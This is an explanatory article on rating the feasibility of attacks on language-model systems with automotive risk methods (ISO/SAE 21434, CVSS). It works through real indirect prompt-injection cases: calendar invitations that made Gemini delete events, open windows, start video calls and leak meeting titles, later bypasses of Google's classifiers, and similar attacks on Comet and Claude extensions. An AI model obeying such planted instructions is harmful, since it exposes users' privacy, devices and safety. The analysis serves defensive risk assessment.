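# Rating the feasibility of plain-language attacks on systems built on language models

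## What feasibility ratings measure and why plain-language attacks reach the top level

Attack feasibility is an estimate of how easy it is to carry out an attack on a technical system. Security engineers estimate feasibility and harm separately, then combine the two into a risk value that helps them decide which weaknesses to treat first. The car industry has unusually explicit rules for rating feasibility. Under its 2021 standard, ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate it on four levels, from "very low" to "high", using one of three methods. These methods come from work on conventional hardware and software, where an attacker typically needs some mix of skill, time, inside knowledge, access and tools.

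Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, take ordinary text or speech as input, and people attack them by writing or saying something. Such an attack may need no skill, no tools and no more access than any customer has, so its feasibility tends to be rated "high". That rating is often right for a single attack, but it doesn't help an engineer rank twenty attacks that all received it, when some work on the first try and others only after days of rewording.

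### Attacks made of ordinary language

A company that builds a product on a language model usually gives the model standing instructions, known as the system prompt. For example, a car company might tell the model to answer questions about its cars, stay polite and offer no discounts. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* attributes the weakness to the way the software then joins the user's message to the system prompt and passes both to the model as a single command. Both are strings of everyday language, so their format does not show which part came from the developer.

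In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types or speaks instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker may have no access to the system, and hides the instructions in content that the system will later read on someone else's behalf, such as an email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate.

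A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. *AI Insights*, British government guidance updated in March 2026, lists role-play, invented personas and layered requests among the usual methods. It distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by saying that jailbreakers want access to the model's "internal workings". This wording is loose, since a jailbreak changes the model's output without changing its workings. The categories also overlap, because a direct injection that gets round a refusal written into the system prompt is a jailbreak too. For a rating, the category matters less than what the attacker needs beforehand. A jailbreaker or direct injector needs a session with the system, while an indirect injector needs a way to get text in front of it and often a victim who causes the system to read that text.

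Engineers have fixed several similar confusions in older systems. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the telephone network once carried control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller with the right whistle could operate the switches. Phone companies stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command in a form field meant for something like a name. Programmers can now prevent this by sending the command and the field's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command.

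A language model has no separate channel of this kind. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and David C points out that nothing in this process distinguishes data from instructions. Developers can train a model to prioritize their own instructions, mark the untrusted passages, or run a detector over the input. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they do not create a boundary between data and instructions, and he thinks there may never be a complete fix.

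Plain-language attacks rate as more feasible because they spare the attacker much of the usual work. Someone attacking conventional software must first find a flaw. Current language models share a flaw that is already public knowledge, so the attacker only has to word the attack and deliver it. This can still take effort. David C expects that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, and advises defenders to watch for the failed attempts.

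### Where feasibility enters a risk analysis

The procedure in ISO/SAE 21434 is called threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. It also has legal weight because UN Regulation No. 155 makes a vehicle-level risk assessment a condition for type approval (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*).

The *Industrial guideline for road vehicles cybersecurity engineering* (2026) from TTVMA, the association of Taiwan's vehicle manufacturers, applies the whole procedure to a headlamp. Engineers start with an asset, the command that controls the lamps, and ask what happens if someone tampers with it. In this example, the lights go out at night and the car hits a tree. The engineers rate the impact of that outcome as severe and identify a threat that could cause it, a forged command. Then they trace each attack path, which is the full sequence of steps from the attacker's first access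 to the harm. The forged command could reach the lamps by three paths, which start at the car's cellular connection, Bluetooth, and the diagnostic port inside the car.

Feasibility enters at this point, as a property of each path. "High" means that an attacker can complete the path with low effort, "very low" that it takes very high effort. A matrix then converts impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and engineers decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce the standard's example matrix:

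| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When several paths lead to the same threat, the standard suggests taking the highest feasibility among them, so one easy path is enough for a high rating. The top row matters most for language models. If every attack on a system rates "high", feasibility no longer affects the ranking, and the risk value depends only on the impact.

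### The three rating methods

The attack-vector method rates feasibility only by the attacker's distance. Attacks over a network rate "high", attacks from an adjacent position such as Bluetooth range "medium", local attacks "low", and attacks that need physical access "very low". For the headlamp, TTVMA rates the cellular path "high", Bluetooth "medium" and the diagnostic port "low". TTVMA suggests using the method early in a project, when there is little design detail.

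In the attack-potential method, engineers add up points for the effort an attack requires. A higher total means the attack is harder and therefore less feasible.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
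| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A sum of 0 to 13 means "high" feasibility, 14 to 19 "medium", 20 to 24 "low", and 25 or more "very low". The tables in Breier and Hou, Unger and colleagues, and TTVMA give the same points and bands. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) lists 10 points for six months instead of 17, but this does not affect the ratings of attacks that take under a month.

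The remaining method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to grade published flaws. It takes only the exploitability sub-score, the part about ease of attack:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Metric | Weights in CVSS v3.1 |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | network 0.85; adjacent 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | low 0.77; high 0.44 |
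| Privileges required (PR) | none 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | none 0.85; required 0.62 |

The largest possible value is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. Bergler (2023), in a software model of the vehicle standard's terms, lists the bands into which the standard divides the possible values: "high" from 2.96 to 3.89, "medium" from 2.00 to 2.95, "low" from 1.06 to 1.99, and "very low" from 0.12 to 1.05. When an attack spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw, which CVSS calls a changed scope, the weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50. The calculations below assume an unchanged scope, in line with Bergler's range.

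Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), who assess companies against the standard, take it as obvious in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* that the three methods will hardly produce the same ratings. In a second example from the TTVMA guideline, for example, an attacker breaks in through the cellular connection and floods the car's internal network with messages. The attack takes up to a week (1 point) and requires experts from several fields (8), confidential information (7) and specialised equipment (4), while the window of opportunity is unlimited (0). The total of 20 points makes its feasibility "low", but judged by attack vector alone it would be "high" because the attacker enters over the cellular network.

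Expertise, inside information and equipment account for 19 of those 20 points, and a plain-language attacker can often do without all of them.

### One injection, factor by factor

In a hypothetical example, a car dealer runs a chat assistant on its public website with no login. An attacker types a direct injection that overrides the dealer's pricing rules, and it works after a few attempts in one afternoon. Schneier on Security mentions a similar real case in which someone tricked a dealership's chatbot into a sale.

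Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, preparing the attack and carrying it out. This attack takes an afternoon, which is less than a day, so elapsed time scores 0. The other four factors also score 0. The attacker needs only a layman's expertise, and TTVMA's example of a layman is an ordinary person who follows publicly described attack steps. The attacker needs no information about the assistant beyond what any visitor can see, which counts as public knowledge. The window of opportunity is unlimited, the level for remote access without preconditions or time limits. A laptop is standard equipment. The sum is 0 out of a possible 57.

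The other methods also give a rating of "high". The attack-vector method does so because the attack arrives over a network. Under CVSS, the attack also needs no privileges, no action by another person and no special conditions, so it gets the maximum exploitability score of 3.89.

An engineer might think this makes the attack look too easy and choose stricter assumptions. Suppose the wording takes several days to get right (1 point), the attacker has to know how assistants of this type behave (proficient, 3), and the attack is indirect, with a limited time for the assistant to read the planted text (an easy window, 1). The sum is 5, still well within the "high" band.

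CVSS scores change much more under the same doubts. If the victim has to ask the assistant to read the planted message, user interaction becomes "required", and the score drops from 3.89 to 2.84, which is "medium". If the engineer decides that the search for working words makes a direct injection complex, the score drops to 2.22, also "medium". That decision is debatable, because *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a risk framework for products built on language models, describes high complexity as a need for specific timing or configuration, and trying out phrasings is not clearly either. So even a simple plain-language attack reaches the top of the CVSS-based scale only under certain readings of the metrics, whereas it reaches the top level by attack potential under almost any reading.

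A rating also depends on whose effort it counts. Breier and Hou rate a hardware attack in which an electromagnetic pulse disrupts the check on a car's start-up or update software. The first person to develop it, with unlimited access to a unit, scores 27 points, "very low". A follower who has the published procedure and the same access scores 11, "high". Smart card evaluators rate the two kinds of effort separately, but ISO/SAE 21434 makes no such distinction. The gap in effort can be even wider with an injection, because the published procedure may be the attack text itself, which a follower only has to copy. If the first attacker was an expert who spent a month on it (10 points) and the copyist needs nothing (0), the standard's level is "high" for both.

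### The width of the "high" band

The "high" band spans 14 values, "medium" 6 and "low" 5. An attack with the highest sum in the "high" band is very different from the one on the dealer's chatbot. It might need an expert (6 points), restricted knowledge (3) and a moderate window (4). The knowledge could be design specifications that a manufacturer shares with its suppliers under a confidentiality agreement, and the window could be physical access to the diagnostic port of an unlocked car. The sum is 13, so the feasibility is "high". If the work took two days instead of one, the sum would be 14 and the feasibility "medium".

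The attack-potential method rates an attack "high" when its scores on the five factors add up to 13 or less, as they do in 153 of the 1,280 possible combinations of levels. In CVSS, only one of the 48 possible combinations rates "high": network access, low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. A "high" by CVSS therefore means that the attacker faces no obstacle on any of the four metrics, but a "high" by attack potential may also describe an attack that requires an engineer with a supplier's documents and a way into the car.

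Published analyses of conventional attacks already show the effect. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, which appeared in 2020, before the final standard, gives a worked example in which one attack step takes an expert 14 days and another takes a proficient attacker one day. It rates both "high". On the point table above, the expert's step scores 10 points and the other, which also requires restricted information, scores 6.

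More recently, *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) used simulations of a lane-keeping system to compare several ways to falsify a car's reported position in its lane. Crude methods, such as sending random values, scored 1 point for the effort required. The paper's own method, which learns the car's normal behaviour from recorded traffic and then shifts the reading gradually, scored 8. All of these methods still rated "high", so the level did not reflect the difference in effort, and those with severe impact all received the maximum risk value of 5. Neither the points nor the level reflected the difference in detection, because the five factors have no separate entry for it. No intrusion monitor flagged more than 2.4% of samples during the gradual attack, while the best one flagged 99.9% of the random values.

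In the same study, a version of the gradual attack that relied on confidential design data scored 21 points, a "low" feasibility rating. Learning from recorded traffic removed the need for that data and some of the time and expertise, which lowered the score to 8, enough to change the rating. Most plain-language attacks score so close to zero that the differences among them don't change their rating.

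Other scales divide this region more finely. Abouelnaga and Jakobs report that EVITA, an earlier risk method for vehicles, has one grade for sums from 0 to 9 and another for 10 to 13. That would separate the dealer's chatbot from the attack that needs an expert and supplier documents, but not the two injections above, which score 0 and 5 points. HEAVENS, another automotive method, does separate the injections. It drops elapsed time, scores the other four factors from 0 to 3 each, and rates sums of 2 or 3 "high" and sums of 0 or 1 "critical", the level above. The chatbot injection scores 0 and the harder one scores 2. But when Röttgermann and colleagues translate HEAVENS results into the vehicle standard's levels, they assign both "critical" and "high" to "high" to match what they call the standard's "long plateau", so the two injections again receive the same rating.

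Because the band is wide, a TARA can also fail to reflect better defences. If the dealer adds safeguards that raise the injection's score from 0 points to 12, an attacker has much more to do, but the feasibility is still "high" and the risk value doesn't change.

### Saturation, clustering and frequency

Saturation occurs when attacks that differ in difficulty all receive the highest feasibility level. On the attack-potential scale, the level saturates before the points do. For example, the lane-keeping attacks with 1 and 8 points both receive the highest level.

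Clustering means that attacks receive nearly the same score, whether or not it is the highest. The weights in CVSS cause it. An attack with the full score of 3.89 drops to 2.84, in the middle of the scale, if it faces any one of three obstacles: the attacker must be within Bluetooth range, must have an ordinary user account, or must wait for the victim to do something. These obstacles are quite different, but each replaces a 0.85 in the formula with 0.62.

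Ratings also cluster at the bottom of the scale. Breier and Hou calculate that under the CVSS-based method, no attack requiring physical access can score above 0.91, so all such attacks are rated "very low". An attack on an open debug port therefore gets the same level as an attack on a key inside a tested security chip.

Both conditions reduce a rating's discriminating power, its ability to give different results to attacks that differ in difficulty, but they need different repairs. If the points still vary within a saturated level, an engineer can report the sum next to the level or narrow the bands. If the points themselves cluster, narrower bands won't separate the attacks, and only another factor or a measurement will help. Simple injections fall between these cases. Their sums spread over perhaps five points at the very bottom of the table, and each of those points depends on a judgement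 that two engineers could make differently. Equal scores are not a fault when the attacks are equally easy, so showing that a rating has lost information requires separate evidence, such as success rates, that the attacks differ.

Feasibility is separate from how often attacks occur. The dealer's chatbot scores 0 points whether nobody ever tries the injection or a hundred people try it every day. Unger and colleagues avoid the word "probability" because nobody can compute feasibility as a statistical chance. Other sources are less careful with their terms. Abouelnaga and Jakobs refer to the "likelihood" of an attack path when they mean its feasibility rating. A railway specification that Unger and colleagues also discuss calculates "likelihood" from ease of access and the effort needed to exploit a flaw, without counting attacks.

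CVSS has the same limit. FIRST, the forum of incident-response teams that manages it, says in its *User Guide* that CVSS does not cover exposure or threat. The numbers also do not come from records of past attacks. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, reports that no ground truth was available for the CVSS equations and that specialists maintain them by expert opinion. An attack scored 3.89 is therefore easier, in those specialists' view, than one scored 2.84, but the scores do not show that it is 37% easier or more common.

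## Calendar invitations that hijacked Google's Gemini assistants

The attack-potential method is not restricted to cars. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, adapted the TARA from ISO/SAE 21434 to private individuals who use Google's Gemini assistants to read email, arrange meetings and control devices at home. They wanted to correct what they saw as an industry misconception that attacking a working AI product takes machine-learning expertise, expensive hardware and inside access. They rated 14 attacks twice on the same scale, once for the assistants as they found them in early 2025 and once for assistants with a set of added defences.

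### From an invitation to an open window

The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation, an email or a shared document whose title contains instructions for the assistant. The attack starts only when the victim asks an ordinary question, such as what meetings are coming up. The assistant fetches the calendar entries to answer, and the planted title enters its context (the text it is working from) along with the genuine ones. This is an indirect prompt injection, and any action the assistant then takes uses the victim's permissions.

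Some of the attacks only changed the assistant's replies, making it read out abuse or recommend an investment and supply a link. Others made it take actions. Gemini has a central model that plans each task and calls on specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices. As a safeguard, Google had blocked these agents from calling each other. But the calendar agent's output, including the planted title, went back to the central model, which could call any of them. Through the central model, an invitation deleted a calendar event, turned on a boiler and opened a window. On Android phones, where the assistant can launch other apps, invitations also started a video call that showed the victim to the attacker, opened a web page that revealed the victim's rough location, and sent out the titles of meetings.

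The attacker had to know the victim's email address, and the invitation had to appear on the victim's calendar. Google Calendar users can choose to show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond. The stricter settings can keep a stranger's invitation off the calendar. Nassi and colleagues reply that most people probably keep the default, and that a spouse, boss or former friend may already be a known sender. The attacks on home devices and other apps also required the victim to continue the conversation, for instance by thanking the assistant.

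The researchers attacked only their own accounts and recorded the results on video. The recordings show that the attacks can work, but not how often. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks the video-call attack into stages, notes that asking Gemini about the calendar does not guarantee that the planted instructions take effect.

### Thirteen attacks with the same score

Nassi and colleagues kept the standard's five factors and added one for the victim's part in the attack. They scored each factor from 0 to 3. A higher score means an easier attack, whereas more points in the standard mean a harder one.

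| Factor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | laptop or phone | GPU or server | cluster of GPUs | tools only threat actors own |
| Expertise | layman | computing graduate | PhD-level AI skills | group of data scientists |
| Window of opportunity | any time | frequent | about once a month | about once a year |
| Knowledge | public | victim's email address | victim's password | how the assistant is implemented |
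| Elapsed time | under a day | under a week | under a month | under a year |
| User interaction | none | frequent request | infrequent request | extensive, such as providing information |

The average of the six scores determines an attack's rating: "very unlikely" below 0.6, "unlikely" from 0.6, "moderately likely" from 1.2, "likely" from 1.8 and "very likely" from 2.4. The researchers call this rating the likelihood of an attack, though it measures feasibility.

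The added factor covers what the victim must do, which the standard's points omit. CVSS v3.1 has only "none" and "required" for this, so asking about tomorrow's meetings counts the same as typing a password into a fake page. On the new scale, asking about meetings scores 2 and giving up the password scores 0.

Nearly all the attacks received the same six scores. The attacker has a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), an unlimited window for the attack (3) and the victim's email address (2), prepares in under a day (3) and waits for the victim to make a common request (2). These scores average 2.5, or "very likely". The only exception is phishing, where the victim must also hand over details. This lowers the interaction score from 2 to 0 and the average to 2.17, or "likely".

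The top level, "very likely", is narrower than the vehicle standard's "high" band. It requires a sum of at least 15 out of 18, which only 84 of the 4,096 possible combinations reach. That is about 2%, compared with 12% for "high" in the standard's table. Thirteen of the 14 attacks still rate "very likely", all with a sum of exactly 15.

Nassi and colleagues reason that the attacks are about equally likely because they all arrive through something the attacker shares with the victim. But the common profile leaves out some differences. The theft of meeting titles took two invitations, while most of the attacks took one. Opening the window required a further reply from the victim. An attack through a shared document should arguably score lower too, since the researchers' own example of an infrequent request is asking to see recent Google Docs. Its interaction score would then be 1, its average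 2.33 and its level "likely".

The clearest difference concerns the assistant's long-term memory, where the researchers rated planted disinformation "very likely" based on someone else's earlier demonstration. Or Yair, one of the three researchers, writes in SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) that their own technique had failed to make Gemini save anything to that memory. So an attack they could not carry out themselves has the same 2.5 rating as the ones they recorded.

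### Why the risks still differ

The attacks all have the same likelihood, but their risk levels range from "low" to "critical" because their impacts differ. Each attack's impact is the highest of its four ratings for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage, and a matrix combines impact with likelihood to give the risk level.

| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
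|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

Thirteen attacks share the top row, so their order depends only on impact. Opening a window is rated critical because someone could photograph the victim at home, while the danger of burglary is rated only severe. Turning on the boiler is rated moderate, and deleting a calendar event is rated minor because the victim can easily restore it.

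Likelihood affected the result only for phishing. Its impact is critical, but because it is only "likely", its risk is "very high" instead of "critical". The top two rows of the matrix are identical up to moderate impact, so a spam attack rated "likely" would still have been a medium risk.

The researchers rate four risks critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. Ten of 14 are high or worse, which is 71%, although the paper gives 73%. The researchers may have counted the video call twice, since they started it both by invitation and by email. That would make 11 of 15, or 73%, and CODE BLUE's *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk on the study, mentions 15 exploits. The researchers also list disinformation as a low risk, although the text describes its impact as minor, which would make the risk medium under the matrix.

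### Rating the defended assistant

A feasibility rating applies to the system with its defences in place. If a product filters incoming text and asks the user before it opens a window, the attacker has to get past both, and the score should include that effort. Engineers therefore rate an attack again after they add a defence, and they call the remaining risk the residual risk. This step matters a great deal for plain-language attacks, because the words take little effort to write, so most of the effort a rating could reflect comes from getting past the defences.

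According to Nassi and colleagues, Google's defences were ineffective or not yet deployed during their tests, so their first set of ratings describes a nearly undefended system. The second set assumes five defences. The assistant would keep each agent's context separate. Simple rules would check text for abusive language and attempts to call an agent. The user would have to confirm operations that involve outside data. The assistant would run a request with and without that data and compare the results. It could not chain agents or tools without approval.

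To defeat all this, they reason, an attacker would need advanced AI skills (1), a cluster of GPUs (1), details of how the defences work (0) and several months (0). The window would still be unlimited (3) and the victim's part would still be a frequent request (2). The sum is 7 and the average 1.17, "unlikely". They apply this to all 14 attacks, with large effects on the risk:

| Attack | Risk before | Risk after |
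|---|---|---|
| Video call, opened window, email theft, worm that spreads by email | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing, theft of meeting titles | Very high | Medium |
| Abuse, boiler, lights, location | High | Low |
| Spam, deleted events, file download | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

One more point on any factor would move the new level from "unlikely", which ends at 1.2, to "moderately likely", because the average would rise to 1.33. For example, if the attacker needed just under a month instead of several months, the six medium risks would become high and the four low risks would become medium.

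This result is close enough to a boundary that it would need good measurements to support it, and there are none. The researchers judged what an attacker would need, but did not attack an assistant with these five defences. They assumed the attacker would use heavy computation to encode the instructions in an unusual form. An attacker who just rephrased the request would not need the GPUs, and might not need to know how the defences work.

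The second rating separates a defended assistant from an undefended one, but it also fails to distinguish between attacks by likelihood. The researchers propose only the limit on chaining against the misuse of a single agent's tools, such as deleting an event. They propose all five defences against attacks that reach home devices or other apps. Getting past five defences should be harder than getting past one, but both kinds of attack receive the same six scores. Phishing loses the 0 for user interaction that had set it apart, although restoring it would only lower the average to 0.83, which is still "unlikely".

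### The same profiles on the vehicle standard's table

The standard's own points give a similar result with much more room for error.

| Factor | Before defences | Points | After defences | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under a day | 0 | up to 6 months | 17 |
| Expertise | proficient | 3 | expert | 6 |
| Knowledge | restricted | 3 | strictly confidential | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited | 0 | unlimited | 0 |
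| Equipment | standard | 0 | specialised | 4 |
| Sum | | 6 | | 38 |
| Feasibility | | High | | Very low |

Some choices in this translation affect the sums but not the levels. An email address is hardly knowledge of the product, so the first sum could be 3. The details of Google's defences might count as confidential (7) rather than strictly confidential (11), which would make the second sum 34.

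Both scales lower the attacks by three levels. On the standard's table, however, the first profile could gain 7 points and still rate "high", and the second could lose 13 and still rate "very low". On the scale that Nassi and colleagues use, both profiles are on a boundary, because 15 is the lowest sum for "very likely" and 7 is the highest for "unlikely". Their scale responds to smaller differences in effort, which is useful when the scores are reliable. When the scores are guesses, a one-point disagreement can change the level.

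The standard's table also removes the only distinction in the first set of ratings, which was between phishing and the other attacks. The table has no factor for user interaction, so phishing scores 6 like the rest, and all 14 attacks rate "high".

### Google's fixes and the attacks that followed

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement printed in their paper, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks, and says that it gave the problem high priority. It extended user confirmations to more sensitive actions, tightened the handling of suspicious links and improved the classifiers that look for injected instructions. It then reran the original attacks and many variations. These measures only partly match the five that the researchers assumed for their second rating, so that rating does not describe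 the product Google shipped.

Yair later tested that product, and Gemini refused every time he tried the original method of triggering the home devices. He then found other plain-language attacks, delivered through notifications from messaging apps, that achieved almost all the earlier outcomes, including the open window and the video call. They could also plant false information in the long-term memory, which the earlier method had not done. SafeBreach reported the attacks to Google on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that its improved classifier stopped them.

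This is the best available evidence on the lower rating, and it contradicts two of the assumptions behind it. Yair's attacks needed neither a GPU cluster nor inside knowledge of the defences. He worked out by trial and error how the new check probably behaved, and he sent ordinary text. Suppose his expertise scores 1 and his preparation time 0, the same harsh values as in the second rating. With standard equipment (3), an unlimited window (3), the victim's contact details (2) and a frequent request (2), the sum is 11 and the average is 1.83, which rates as "likely", two levels above "unlikely".

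On the standard's table, the attack's feasibility rating depends almost entirely on how long he worked, which SafeBreach's account does not include. The new defences were a response to the February report, so he had less than six months to defeat them. If he needed most of that time, the attack scores 17 points for time, 6 for expertise and 3 for knowledge, and the total of 26 makes its feasibility "very low". If he needed less than a month, time scores 4 and the total of 13 makes its feasibility "high".

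Calendar invitations could still be used to attack Gemini after the changes Google made following the first study. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) describes one such attack by the security company Miggo. The victim received an invitation with instructions in its description and later asked Gemini a question such as whether Saturday was free. Gemini then wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new event that the attacker could read, and gave the victim a harmless answer. According to Miggo, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the instructions looked like something any user might ask for, so defences that look for suspicious patterns had little to detect. Google fixed this flaw too.

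The outcome of Miggo's attack closely resembles the theft of meeting titles in the 2025 study, one of the six risks that fell from "very high" or "critical" to medium. The attack used ordinary equipment, a channel open at any time, the victim's address and a request that users make often, which together score 10 points. Even if expertise and time both score 0, the average is 1.67, or "moderately likely". An attack through this channel can therefore be rated "unlikely" only if it needs special hardware or inside information.

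OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) records a flaw in Google's business product, Gemini Enterprise, that exposed companies' email, calendars and documents. Researchers found the flaw, and Google fixed it before anyone reported harm.

Other companies' assistants have different defences, so they need their own ratings even when the invitation is similar. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that researchers at Zenity Labs used an invitation to make Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent, steal local files and take over an account with the password manager 1Password. The user only had to ask Comet to handle the appointment. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reports that an attacker could take control of a computer with a single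 calendar event, because the extensions to Anthropic's Claude app ran with full system privileges and nothing separated the calendar from the tools that execute commands.

These reports disagree about what counts as user interaction. Nassi and colleagues call their invitations a "1/2-click" attack because the victim has to ask the assistant something, but does so every day anyway. LayerX calls its attack "zero-click", although it also begins with a user's request. TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* gives that flaw a CVSS rating of 10 out of 10. Under CVSS v3.1, an attack that requires user interaction can score at most 9.6. A shared definition would matter even more on the six-factor scale, where a one-point drop in the interaction score moves the common profile out of the top level.

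Malicious calendar invitations are as easy to deliver as the ratings assume. Zorz (2026) reports in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* that the security company Check Point counted a few thousand malicious invitation emails a month in April 2026 and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. These campaigns target people with fake sign-in pages and malware, so the counts don't measure how often anyone attacks an assistant. But the campaigns cost the senders almost nothing, and an invitation can reach the calendar even when a filter has quarantined the email that carried it.

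### Differences that appear once there are defences

Yair's account also shows that Google's defences made some outcomes harder than others. He needed only minor adjustments to the 2025 format to change what the assistant told the victim, but he had to find a new kind of attack to open a window. Starting the video call also required getting past a check on web addresses. In the 2025 ratings, spam, the window and the video call had the same likelihood, both before and after the assumed defences.

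An engineer could recover part of this difference by rating each attack path against the defences in its way. Suppose the minor adjustments took a proficient attacker less than a week. With the values used above, changing the assistant's replies would then score 14 points on the six-factor scale, and opening the window would score 11. Both scores are "likely", so the engineer would have to report the sums to show the difference. On the standard's table, the replies would score 7 points and the window between 13 and 26, depending on how long the search took. The two levels could differ on that table only if the search took more than a month.

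The rating also depends on whether the engineer is assessing a known attack or the outcome it leads to. Gemini refused the original window attack every time, which justifies a very low rating for that attack, but an attacker could still reach the window by another route. The vehicle standard suggests giving a threat the highest feasibility among its paths, so one new phrasing that works can raise the rating even if all the old ones are blocked. Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, and Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, argues that there are infinitely many such attacks and no way to block them as a class. If so, a low rating for an outcome is always provisional.

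Google describes its own work in similar terms. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports, generates variants of them, and uses these to retrain its classifiers and the Gemini model. It can change some rules, such as which actions need confirmation, through a quick configuration update. To test a defence, its engineers run simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with it on and with it off.

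Tests like these could replace some of the guesswork in a re-rating, because they measure how much each defence reduces the success rate of a known set of attacks. Gavish reports that hardening the model has lowered the success rate but gives no figures.

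## Voice assistants in cars

Carmakers are building assistants much like Gemini into new vehicles. Engineers can rate attacks on these assistants with the methods in ISO/SAE 21434, without the changes that Nassi and colleagues made for the home. But the standard's three methods can give very different feasibility ratings for the same spoken sentence.

### What the assistants can read and control

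BMW Group's January 2026 announcement, *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction*, describes an iX3 assistant built on Amazon's Alexa+. Drivers can speak freely instead of using set commands, and one request can build on another. In BMW's example, a driver asks where the world's most famous painting hangs and then tells the car to go there. The assistant operates vehicle functions, sets the navigation and answers general questions. Drivers can also link an Amazon account to find music, news and other content more easily. The trade publication eMove360 gave mid-April 2026 as the launch date in Germany, with other BMW models to follow from the second half of the year.

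Earlier voice assistants in cars carried out only a fixed list of commands, which limited what an attacker could achieve by speaking. An assistant built on a language model accepts any sentence and may combine functions in ways its developers did not anticipate.

*Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen et al., 2026) places Volkswagen's IDA, which uses ChatGPT, and Mercedes-Benz's MBUX Virtual Assistant, which uses Gemini, in the same generation of assistants. It reports that assistants in production cars can already adjust the climate control, windows and lighting, use navigation and reservation services, and learn a driver's preferences, but it does not list steering or braking.

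An assistant that can't steer the car can still contribute to a crash by distracting the driver. Stappen and colleagues cite research in which drivers took up to 27 seconds to regain their full attention after a voice interaction. They also expect busy drivers to confirm requests they would otherwise question. If so, confirmation prompts, which Google relied on more heavily after the calendar attacks, offer less protection in a moving car.

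The assistants also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. On CAR-bench, a benchmark for car assistants, even leading reasoning models succeeded consistently on fewer than half of the tasks that required clearing up an ambiguous request.

### Assets, poison paths and trigger paths

Stappen and colleagues, from BMW Group Research and the Technical University of Munich, developed a method called AgentHeLLM for finding attacks on voice assistants in cars. Engineers who use it list what an attack could harm separately from how an attacker could cause that harm. Existing lists often mix the two. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks, has ten categories of threats to AI agents. By the researchers' count, seven name an attack method, two name a consequence and one names both. "Memory poisoning", for example, is a method that an attacker could use to leak the driver's location,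 frighten the driver or bias the assistant's recommendations.

AgentHeLLM defines assets as things that people value, not components of the car. It lists seven for the driver and passengers, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights: health, mental well-being, privacy, knowledge and belief, property, reputation, and relationships. An attacker could harm the driver's reputation by making the assistant announce an appointment with a psychiatrist in front of colleagues, or drain an electric car's battery by running the heating at full power. Other road users, the driver's contacts and the manufacturer can also be victims.

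Engineers describe the routes to these harms by drawing the system as a graph of actors, such as the driver, the assistant and a partner company's agent, and datasources, such as an inbox or the assistant's memory. An actor can read from a datasource, write to it, start a conversation with another actor, or respond in one that is already open.

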